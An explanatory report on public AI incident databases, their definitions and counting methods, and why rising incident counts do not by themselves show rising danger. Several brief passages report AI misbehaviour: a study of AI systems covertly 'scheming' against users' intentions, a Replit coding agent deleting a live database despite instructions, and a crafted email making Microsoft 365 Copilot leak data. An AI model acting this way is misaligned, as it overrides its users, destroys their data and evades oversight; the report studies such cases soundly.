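# AI incident databases and incident monitoring: what counts can and cannot show, and what aviation and other high-reliability industries teach

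## What counts as an AI incident, and who keeps the records

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm, such as when a driverless car hits a pedestrian, a false facial recognition match leads to an arrest, or a fraudster clones a daughter's voice to extort money from her parents. Since 2020 several organisations have kept public databases of such events, modelled on the shared failure records in aviation and computer security. Engineers and policymakers can use them to look up what has gone wrong before. People also cite the growing totals as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. Whether the totals support that claim depends first on what each entry represents.

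### How an event becomes an entry

On 22 March 2026 a Serve Robotics food delivery robot drove into the glass wall of a bus shelter in Chicago's West Town neighbourhood and shattered it. Two days later ABC7 Chicago published surveillance footage of the crash in *Video shows delivery robot crash into CTA bus shelter in West Town* (2026). 404 Media covered the crash the same week in *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*, amid a local protest against such robots. Serve Robotics told both outlets that it had no reports of injuries. In April the company put an apology advertisement on the same shelter, and the local news site Block Club Chicago reported on the advertisement.

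That last story is the only source attached to *Incident 1567* (2026) in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive maintained by a small organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a link to an article through a web form. The submitter copies in the article's title, author, date and full text, proposes a date for the event, and either names an existing entry that the article belongs to or leaves that field blank. The stored article is called a "report". An editor then decides whether the report describes something new and, if so, writes an entry with a title, a description of about 500 characters, a date, and lists of who built the system, who operated it and whom it harmed.

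The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for an editor to answer first: whether there is a specific event, whether an AI system can be identified in it, whether that system helped to cause the harm, whether there was harm or a credible near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. The causal question is a but-for test, which an event fails if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. For example, a leak of staff data from a company's AI programme fails if it happened through ordinary access controls, because the AI did not help to cause it. A chatbot outage usually fails the question about harm, even if thousands of users complain.

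Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, is listed as the editor of Incident 1567. The entry dates from 4 July, 104 days after the crash. Its title describes the robot as "reportedly" crashing because AIID collects public allegations and does not investigate them. The entry also includes the company's later admission that all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the bus shelter's glass.

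### Whether the harm has to happen

In aviation, an accident involves loss of life or substantial damage, while an incident is a case in which the risk of an accident rose substantially (McGregor 2020, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*). A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if it burns them. AI researchers tend not to make this distinction, and "incident" has come to cover the harm itself. The term "AI accident" never caught on to the same degree, and it would leave out deliberate misuse such as deepfake fraud.

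A near miss is an event that caused no harm but easily could have. A hazard is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The databases classify near misses and hazards differently. As of July 2025, the field had no consensus definition of an incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

AIID's definition covers any alleged harm "or near harm" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines incidents more narrowly. Under its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. Anything that could plausibly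 lead to such harm is a hazard. A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), defines an incident as a sudden disruption, loss or crisis that has come to public notice, even if it only "potentially causes harm". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reproduces that definition.

| Collection | Harm nearly happened | Risk, but no event yet |
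|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident | Filed separately as an "issue" |
| OECD monitor | Hazard | Hazard, if harm is plausible |
| AIAAIC | Incident | Not an incident: the definition requires a sudden event |

Laws that oblige companies to report to authorities use narrower terms again, mostly tied to grave harm.

AIID's editors count an event as "near harm" only if something outside the system interrupted a chain of events that could easily have ended in harm. A robot that thrashes about until a nearby worker cuts the power meets this test, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard worked. A voice-cloning scam counts as near harm if a bank employee stops the customer from wiring the money. A wrong answer from a chatbot that nobody relied on is at most an issue.

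These differences affect what readers find under the same heading. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives one combined total for incidents and hazards. Of the 17 entries at the top of its list in early December 2026, nine were hazards, and seven of those recorded warnings or advice, including statements by Elon Musk on human extinction, the Greek prime minister to students on deepfakes, and Denmark's central bank on cyber and market risk. This is a tiny sample, but AIID's guide by default excludes forecasts and speculative scenarios from its incidents, so a statement counted in the OECD's total may not be counted in AIID's.

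### The main collections

AIID is the oldest of the collections with a published design. McGregor built it at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and civil society groups, and it opened to the public in November 2020. He complained that companies kept repeating one another's mistakes because the field had no shared record of its failures, only private lists in online documents and code repositories. He borrowed the idea of searchable narratives of past failures from aviation's accident database, and the idea of a permanent number for each case from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), a register of software security flaws. The number lets researchers and companies refer to the same case without ambiguity. Several reports on one event share a number. Incident 3, for instance, joined 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

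McGregor thought the number of reports could also serve as a rough proxy for public interest in an incident. But that number can understate press coverage. At least three outlets covered the Chicago crash, while its entry, Incident 1567, holds one report.

The AI Incident Database depends on very few people. Its *About* page lists two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor, and credits Atherton with contributing 902 new incidents, more than half of all those in the database. His choices of what to look for therefore affect what the database contains. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) reports 148 new entries for May to July 2026, which took the numbering to 1618. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, because he noticed manipulated videos around the country's election and then searched back through the local press for earlier cases that outside media had missed. The database has since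 listed an Incident 1683. The highest number is slightly above the number of distinct incidents, because an entry that editors merge into another keeps its old number as a redirect.

The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automated. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model (GPT-4o mini, according to the OECD) filters out those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one (GPT-4o) sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and if most articles on an event get a different label from the event's first one, the majority label replaces it. Another model generates the title, summary and harm type from three articles in different outlets. Finally, the software compares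 the new summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, and a model checks whether they describe the same event.

This had produced a collection of about 19,565 incidents and hazards by 2 December 2026, some twelve times the size of AIID. The OECD page had listed about 18,100 in early October, so the monitor was growing by roughly 25 entries a day. The methodology page gives two figures for the daily yield, around 10 and an average of 30, and the actual growth is closer to the second. The OECD warns that it does not verify the news it draws on and that the collection probably covers only a subset of all incidents worldwide.

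AIAAIC began as a list kept by Charlie Pownall, a specialist in reputation management, and was one of the private lists that McGregor cited in 2020. Like AIID, it takes submissions from the public. The word "controversies" in its name indicates that it covers more than harm.

The fourth collection, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, uses language models to classify AIID's entries (1,600 by the tracker's own count) by type of risk, cause, kind of harm and severity. It gathers no cases of its own, so its total rises when AIID's does, and citing both as separate evidence of a trend counts the same incidents twice. The classifications are also provisional. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers, but the team has not yet completed a systematic validation.

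### One incident or many

Between May and July 2026, the chat platform Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts. Its automated image moderation had flagged spreadsheets, chessboards and other harmless grids as prohibited material. A bug then turned intended temporary upload restrictions into bans and prevented accounts from being restored automatically after reviewers cleared them. Windows Central, in *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, traces the public controversy to a single user's post about the flaw. The AI Incident Database (AIID) records all of this as one entry with two reports, *Incident 1585* (2026), which counts the same in the total as an incident involving one robot and one bus shelter.

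Whether this should count as one incident depends on what the count is for. One is enough for someone counting distinct bugs in moderation systems, but someone counting people who lost their accounts needs the figure of 8,000. The period the incident covers is also open to choice. Discord's post on X mentions around 200 accounts banned over one weekend, while the larger figure covers everything since May. The entry is dated 7 July, when the company acknowledged the problem, although AIID's rules prefer the day on which harm first occurred. Presumably no source gave the date of the first wrongful ban.

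The OECD's monitor also has a single entry for the case, *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026). It has two entries for a similar failure at Meta, *Instagram AI Moderation Triggers Mass Account Bans and User Outcry* (2025), from June 2025, and *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025), from August. Both describe thousands of wrongful suspensions, and they look like two stages of one continuing problem, though Meta denied that the problem was widespread. Such splits are likely because the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage will probably become a separate event. The monitor can therefore count a failure twice if it returns to the news after two months.

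For delivery robots, by contrast, AIID's more cautious human editors made more entries than the OECD's software did. Two days after the Serve crash, a robot from another company, Coco, smashed a second Chicago bus shelter. AIID gave that crash a separate entry, *Incident 1568* (2026), although the only report attached to it has both crashes in its headline. The OECD's monitor has one entry, *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), for the Chicago crashes and a further crash in Valence.

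AIID's approach to repetition comes from *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022). The paper's example is facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints. The database had received at least nine reports about these systems, but none documented a Palestinian whom the software had misidentified. Under the old rules, the editors had to either stretch the definition of an incident or discard the reports. The paper proposed a second tier, the "issue", for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected. An issue works much like a known software vulnerability, which people can act on before a break-in.

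They then considered the opposite case, in which every misidentification at the checkpoints reached the database. Giving each one its own entry would overwhelm the editors, so the authors introduced the "variant", an incident that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. Each variant is listed under the first incident and shares its number, with a unique suffix added. The authors also had generative models in mind, since a system that answers millions of people can repeat one failure thousands of times. In a blog post on the same proposal, McGregor and colleagues expected the curve of incidents to "soon become vertical".

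In principle, this makes AIID's total a count of distinct failures, with repeats stored under existing entries. In practice, similar failures can get separate entries. The Serve and Coco crashes cannot be variants of each other because all three conditions must hold and different companies built the robots. Editors may also give a repeat its own entry when merging it into an older one would hide a distinct place, actor or official response. The guide allows separate entries for a campaign and an event within it when both are useful to look up, and the same report may support both.

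In Atherton's list of new entries for mid-2026, a single entry can cover events of very different scale. Scammers sent two Florida households AI-generated pictures of their missing dogs and asked for a vet's fee, and these cases are two entries. An investment scam network that spread over 15,500 web domains is one entry. The Waymo robotaxis that reportedly drove into closed motorway construction zones in two states are also one entry. The guide's recurring test for a separate entry is whether it would be useful for retrieval. That test is sound for a catalogue that people search, but it makes the number of entries a poor statistic. Sidhu and colleagues still list when to count repeated or widespread failures as one incident as an open problem in the field.

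### Harms that have no date

Everything so far assumes a distinct event, but some of the gravest harms from automated systems build up slowly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the difficulty of recording them. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. Nobody can say precisely when the faulty algorithmic components entered the process or when the harm to a separated family ends. AIID records the scandal as one incident, but its editors could as defensibly have made an entry for every family, and the paper does not settle which is better.

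YouTube's recommendations are a harder case. One AIID entry concerns an allegation that, after the 2020 US election, the site showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. If there was harm, it was to political life as a whole and too diffuse for any one person to report.

The guide lists the dates to use for such cases, in order of preference: the day of the event, the first documented harm, the first identifiable event in a series, the filing of a lawsuit or start of an investigation, the first public report, and, as a last resort, the source's publication date. An entry about software that allegedly helped Californian petrol stations coordinate their prices is dated 22 June 2022, so it appears as a single point on a chart of incidents over time, even though such a scheme would cost drivers money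 at every fill-up.

AIID's rules have also tightened. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that AIID chose to index harms to society even without clear harm to individuals. Under the 2026 guide, AIID files a source that shows only a statistical disparity, with no identifiable decisions or transactions, as an issue until someone can trace the individual cases. A hiring tool that lowers thousands of applicants' scores by a few points each may therefore add nothing to the incident total, even though one rejected applicant who can document the decision adds an entry.

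## Why a rising count does not show rising danger

The most quoted figures on AI incidents come from an annual survey of the field by Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 362 documented incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The count had stayed under 100 a year until 2022. One of the report's top findings describes "incidents rising sharply". The data come from AIID and start in 2012, eight years before the database opened, because the series assigns each entry to the year the event happened.

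The count grew by a factor of 1.55 in a single year, but it could have grown that much even while AI was becoming much safer to use.

### Three quantities in one number

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use AI systems, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. As an equation:

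count = exposure × harm rate × recording probability

Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. The harm rate is harms divided by exposure, so multiplying exposure by the harm rate gives the number of harms that happened. The recording probability is the chance that a harm ends up in the database.

Growth from one year to the next multiplies in the same way. The factor of 1.55 is the growth in exposure, times the growth in the harm rate, times the growth in the recording probability, and the database supplies only the product. Suppose that the use of AI doubled between 2024 and 2025. What happened to harm per use then depends entirely on recording:

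| Use | Recording probability | Harm per use, relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | Unchanged | 1.55 ÷ 2 = 0.78 |
| Doubled | Halved | 1.55 ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 1.55 |
| Doubled | Up by half | 1.55 ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 0.52 |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity for AI as a whole, but they are not unreasonable. For chatbots, a doubling of use may be too low: Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly US users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. The recording probability could fall if newspapers lost interest in deepfake scams, or if more of the harm took place in private conversations. It could rise if more reporters covered AI, or if editors searched in more languages. In general, harm per use rose only if the product of use and recording probability grew by a factor of less than 1.55.

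The first row of the table also shows that "danger" can mean either total harm or harm per use, since total harm rises by 55% even though each use is safer than before. A government deciding how many investigators to hire needs the total, while someone deciding whether to get into a robotaxi needs the rate. Mengesha and colleagues found this pattern among US chatbot users who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that such conversations roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, while the number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose about 1.7-fold. Both estimates are rough because they rely heavily on figures that OpenAI published about its own product.

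AI as a whole has no single measure of exposure, because miles driven cannot be added to conversations held. The count of 362 is therefore a sum across many kinds of harm, each contributing its own exposure multiplied by its harm rate and its probability of being recorded. This is important for the argument that trends can be trusted even if totals cannot.

### From a harm to an entry

The probability that a harm is recorded depends on several filters, all of which it must pass to become an entry. Mengesha and colleagues describe these filters as a funnel.

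Someone has to detect a harm before it can be reported. A mother who has paid a fake kidnapper soon finds out, but a job applicant may never learn that a program gave them a low score. An AIID entry from mid-2026 concerns an allegation that Eightfold AI's hiring tools secretly scored applicants. Such a practice can continue for years before any outsider knows enough to report it.

The person must then attribute the harm to AI, which is easy if a car has no driver and harder if a bank turns down a loan. Even when AI's role is obvious, it is often unclear which system was involved. Booth's TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer. In the article, Atherton attributes this to coverage of scams, which names the platform where a scam circulated but seldom the tool that made the fake video.

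Disclosure depends on incentives. A company that publishes a frank account of a failure may give future plaintiffs evidence against it. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, McGregor (2026) named this conflict between safety data and product liability as a reason accident reports are politically difficult to collect. Governments can also have reasons to withhold information, for example in terrorism cases.

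Most of what people do disclose still has to interest a journalist. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that news coverage favours incidents that are novel or emotive, have a human story, or involve a death. By that standard, an AI coding assistant that deletes a user's files against instructions is unlikely to make the news.

Then somebody has to submit the article to the database. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to AIID, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in articles they happen to come across rather than searching systematically. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) report in *From Incidents to Insights* that the most prolific contributors are current or former AIID editors. They also judge that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the database. Finally, the event has to fall within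 the database's scope. AIID excludes, for instance, a statistical disparity that no one can trace to individual decisions.

Because the filters multiply, small changes in each can add up to a large change in the count. Suppose there are six filters and half of the cases that reach each one pass it. About 1.6% of harms then become entries. If the share passing each filter rises from 50% to 60%, about 4.7% become entries, and the database grows three times as fast even though the number of harms hasn't changed. The real filters are neither equal nor independent, but changes in them still compound.

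Some kinds of harm dominate the record because they are more likely to be reported. In Mengesha and colleagues' examples, a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates is easily recorded, as is a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the US and draws a public statement from the company. Algorithmic bias revealed through litigation has a moderate chance of being recorded. Their example of a harm with a poor chance is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

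### What moves the record besides harm

AIID's staff warn against reading its growth as a trend in harm. The clearest example is in the mid-2026 batch of entries, where 14 of the 25 that Atherton grouped under political influence operations come from Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Without his search of the local press, the group might have had as few as 11 entries. He tells readers not to treat such concentrations as measures of how often harm occurred in a country or period, since they partly reflect what he was researching. The search improved the archive but made the quarter harder to compare with the previous one.

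Delays also distort the counts. The first delay is between an event and the first published report on it, for which the AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page lists a separate chart. This delay varies widely by type of harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 170 days for incidents with autonomous vehicles and a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. A few very late reports can raise a mean considerably, so comparing it with a median exaggerates the difference, but the difference is still large. The second delay is between the first report and the database entry, and it was over three months for the Chicago delivery robot.

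As a result, the counts for past years keep growing. Stanford HAI warns of this in a footnote, and so does Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the series for a wide audience. In Atherton's list, at least 47 of the 148 entries in the mid-2026 batch are dated before 2026, including an allegedly wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021. Of those 47, 37 are from 2025, and they add about a tenth to that year's count of 362, which Stanford HAI had published only in April.

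Critics of the series should concede that late additions probably hide growth more often than they create it, because the latest year has had the least time to collect them. But the growth factor of 1.55 depends on when someone downloads the data and on which old cases an editor has recently looked for.

Language and geography also affect which incidents are counted. Richards and colleagues found that AIID's sources were almost all in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose to investors, notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, calculates that African countries account for about 4.2% of AIID's records and 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD's monitor, although nearly a fifth of the world's population lives there.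 Some of the gap may reflect lower use of AI. But most of the African cases are deepfakes, scams and other harms involving information, which are the easiest to spot from outside. Iradukunda suspects that harms inside institutions go unseen because so few people there are monitoring them.

AIID's editors are trying to improve the database's poor coverage of Africa by scanning regional news and fact-checking services. When they succeed, incidents there are more likely to be recorded, so the count rises even if incidents are no more frequent. If coverage were equally poor every year, it would distort the total but not the trend.

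Stanford HAI cites the OECD's monitor, whose monthly number of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, as further evidence of the rise. The two databases use different methods, but both depend on the news, and Mengesha and colleagues think it likely that their sources overlap substantially. If journalists write more about AI harms, both counts go up, so one does not independently confirm the other.

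A search by the same researchers shows how much press coverage can inflate the automated count. They looked in the OECD's monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the problem in general, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Individual cases did increase, but most of the 77 entries came from the press returning to a subject that had become a major story.

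### Correcting for attention

The number of reports per incident in AIID, McGregor's proxy for public interest, is an unreliable way to correct the rising count for any effect of press attention. It depends on how long a volunteer keeps looking for articles as well as on how much the press wrote. Richards and colleagues analysed 962 incidents with 4,743 reports, between 1 and 58 per incident, and decided against using this measure. They found that a single prolific submitter often adds most of the reports on an incident. One such submitter described stopping when new articles contained nothing new or when time ran out.

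The measure of attention therefore has to come from outside the database. The OECD compares incidents with AI news in general, and reports on the front page of its monitor that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news" even though they seem to receive more media attention. This suggests that coverage of AI as a whole grew faster than coverage of its failures, which is a useful corrective to the AI Index's chart. But the falling share is not evidence that AI became safer, because AI news also includes share prices, product launches and data-centre disputes, and more coverage of any of these would lower the share even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

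In a more targeted comparison, Shaffer Shane and colleagues studied scheming, meaning cases in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers did not intend. They collected more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations and command-line sessions that users had shared on X, and identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9-fold over that period. Since people might have been talking more about scheming, the researchers also counted posts that discussed it, which grew 1.7-fold. By this measure, attention explains only part of the rise, because incidents relative to discussion still almost tripled.

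This is better evidence than a bare count, and it points towards a real increase in such behaviour. But it does not show how much of the increase comes from exposure. If people gave AI agents far more work in March than in October, incidents would have increased even if the agents misbehaved no more often per task. People's willingness to post screenshots may also have changed in ways that the number of general posts does not capture.

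### Does the trend survive if the bias is stable?

The AI Index series could show the trend in harms correctly even if AIID, the database it uses, misses most of them, as long as AIID records the same share each year. If that share were 2%, the counts would be far below the total, but the ratio between two years' counts would match the ratio between actual harms. Mengesha and colleagues rely on a version of this argument for their own method, reasoning that stable biases cancel between two periods if the way of measuring stays fixed.

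If the probability of recording a harm stays constant, 1.55 times as many entries does mean 1.55 times as many harms. But this calculation does not account for changes in how much AI is used. The argument can therefore support the claim that AI causes more harm in total, but it does not show whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use.

Even the claim about total harm depends on the probability of recording an incident having stayed constant, and there are good reasons to doubt that it has. Atherton told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. AIID's capacity to record incidents can also change. In January 2026, *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) described a tight budget and rising hosting costs, and listed automated pipelines among the things new money would pay for. A pipeline that found ten times as many articles would raise the incident count, and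 a funding shortfall would lower it, even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

A shift in the kinds of harm is harder to notice, because it can change the overall share of harms recorded even if each kind is still just as likely to be recorded. If a database records 1% of biased decisions and 20% of deepfake scams, a year with 900 biased decisions and 100 scams adds 9 + 20 = 29 entries. If the next year has 800 biased decisions and 200 scams, it adds 8 + 40 = 48 entries. The count rises by about two-thirds, although there were 1,000 harms in both years.

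The numbers are invented, but the real record has changed in this direction. The MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate images, voices or video, after a steep increase since 2022. Booth reports that entries on misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while those on malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. These figures cover only what reached the database, so they don't measure how much the underlying harms changed. But the 2025 entries describe a different mix of events from those of 2021, when autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the most common subjects.

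Recording can also decline as a harm spreads. News outlets that report the first deepfake scam in a town probably won't report the fiftieth. Booth cites an estimate that the chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the start of 2026. If each image had its own entry, 15 minutes of output would match everything AIID has collected since its founding. For harms on that scale, the count could level off while the harm kept growing, so a flat count would be no better a guide to danger than a rising one.

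Comparing only one type of harm avoids the problem of the shifting mix, and for autonomous vehicles the count can be checked against a more complete record. California requires every company testing them on public roads to report any collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with AIID's entries on autonomous vehicles from January 2019 to February 2025. If the database had captured a steady share of events, the two series should have moved together. The correlation between the monthly figures was only 0.123, and shifting one series by up to six months in either direction did not produce a significant match.

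They also used each series separately to classify every month into a phase, such as "rapid expansion". The two classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The official reports showed five changes in the level of collisions. AIID's entries showed two of them, but not those in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023, which the researchers link to the pandemic and to the robotaxi company Cruise suspending its operations.

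This test is somewhat unfair to the database. AIID never had more than four such entries in a month, against as many as 22 official reports, and with numbers that small, chance would weaken the match even if the recorded share never changed. The two sources also cover different things. California's reports include minor scrapes, while AIID's entries include some crashes outside the state and some involving Teslas under human supervision. The sources might match better on a trend over several years than on monthly changes. Still, vehicles should be a favourable case, because the companies are identifiable, the crashes are visible and the press is very interested. Most other AI harms have no mandatory record, so nobody can check whether the recorded share has stayed the same.

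## What can be learned from incident records without a rate

Some uses of incident records do not require knowing what share of harms the records capture. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists uses including preventing repeats, spotting new risks, evaluating safeguards and estimating risks for insurers. Insurers and anyone checking whether a safeguard reduced harm need a rate, but an engineer who wants to avoid repeating another company's mistake mainly needs a good account of it.

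### Proof that a harm occurs, and a minimum number

A single well-documented case of harm proves that this kind of harm occurs, which refutes a claim that it is purely hypothetical. Many incident records, however, do not show actual harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools with permissions someone has given them. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. In another, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented a customer losing any. Only the first is evidence of harm, although both are called incidents. By this standard, 184 of the 487 records involve harm. Of the 285 records that are vulnerability disclosures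 or research demonstrations, only five do.

Incident records can expose gaps in safety tests by showing that a type of failure happens. InjecAgent, a benchmark for AI agents, has 1,054 test cases, and in every one an attacker triggers the failure. Kumar and colleagues found 92 failures with no attacker. An agent could therefore pass every InjecAgent case and still be prone to a type of failure that is known to happen. This is true even if the 92 cases are unrepresentative.

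Records can also reveal harms that earlier lists left out. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 incidents and found one harm, which they call "overburdening ecosystems", that was missing from the earlier taxonomies they had reviewed. For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-generated submissions that they closed their online submission portals.

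If the entries describe real and distinct events, their number is also a lower bound on how many such events occurred. Duplicates, false allegations and mere warnings make this bound unreliable, so the records need cleaning first. *Whose Risks Count?* combined AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, removed OECD entries that involved no harm, and merged duplicates. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor. A month later, the monitor's own total was about 18,100.

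A minimum cannot establish a trend, because a higher minimum for one year does not show that more incidents happened that year.

### Causes and recurring failures

Repeated accounts of similar failures can show how a harm comes about and who could have prevented it. Li and colleagues recorded who was harmed and what went wrong in each of their 499 incidents. The most common failure was malicious use, in 198 incidents, while models invented facts in 56. Some harms required two failures, as when a chatbot invented information that ended up in court because the user had not checked it. Fixing either failure would have prevented the harm.

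Most incidents in this sample harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. An earlier study of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found the opposite. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to the different ways generative AI causes harm. But deepfakes also attract news coverage, so the sample is better evidence that non-users are harmed than of how often this happens.

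The largest of these studies, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), classified 1,331 incidents that harmed or could have harmed someone under 18. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from AIID. The most common harms to individual children were to dignity or identity (475 incidents, including 316 sexualised depictions) and to mental health (409). The researchers also assigned each incident one primary failure. In 779 cases it was in how people had deployed, governed or relied on the system, in 297 it was misuse, and in only 196 it was a technical failure of the model. They conclude that testing models cannot by itself anticipate the harms most often documented for children.

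The individual cases support that conclusion. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into nude images. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so safeguards for its users could not have protected them.

The proportions are weaker evidence, as the researchers acknowledge. Dependence on a chatbot develops in private and rarely produces an event that a journalist can report, so the ranking of harms reflects what gets reported. About 86% of the cases come from the OECD's monitor, which can split one long-running story into several entries. The two people classifying the incidents also agreed only moderately on the failures, scoring 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.8 for firm conclusions.

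Recording only one failure per incident also hides some causes. At a high school near Baltimore, a weapons detector flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues classify this as a reliability failure of the system, but they attribute the incident's severity to the lack of a human check before the armed response.

News reports rarely contain enough detail to identify technical causes. Richards and colleagues cite Macrae's 2022 analysis of the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car as an exception. It identified 24 sources of risk, but Macrae could draw on published reports by official investigators, which most incidents in AIID lack.

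Patterns across records are also weak evidence about causes. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, harm occurred in 8% of the generative AI cases where an agent needed human approval to act and in 54% of those where it was fully autonomous. But the approval group contains only two records of real-world attacks or spontaneous failures, while the fully autonomous group has 33. The rest are disclosures and demonstrations, which almost never involve harm, so the gap may only reflect how the cases came to light. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests calculating the range in which the true difference could lie, given the share of incidents that go unreported. The range widens as that share grows, so for most AI harms it would probably rule out very little.

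### What companies disclose beforehand

Companies with shares listed in the US must describe their material risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A risk is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Researchers can check these descriptions against records of later incidents.

The researchers behind *Whose Risks Count?* found 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had made filings both before and after. They used language models to sort incidents and passages from the filings into 24 types of risk, and then checked whether the company had disclosed the type of risk that each incident involved:

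| | Disclosed after the incident | Not disclosed after |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed before** | 845 | 7 |
| **Not disclosed before** | 99 | 950 |

Half of the incidents thus belonged to a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after. Filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but only 2% of those that harmed society more broadly, for example by spreading disinformation. Alphabet's filings had already warned of the type of risk involved when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. They did not cover the type of harm caused when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

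This comparison needs no exposure figures because it sets each incident against the company's own filings. The contrast between kinds of harm is also unlikely to be due to which companies are in the sample. Companies had disclosed 1% of the harms to society in advance, compared with 29% when the researchers randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within a year.

The 50% figure comes from a narrow sample. Five companies account for 76% of the incidents, and the sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Incidents of malicious use make up 43% of the full collection but only 8% of the matched sample, often because nobody had identified the company involved. The matching also gave companies credit for general statements. In a check of 94 incidents that counted as disclosed, one coder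 found that 43 rested on such statements, for example Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed". A missing disclosure does not show that a company broke the law, because a harm can be grave for its victims and still immaterial to investors.

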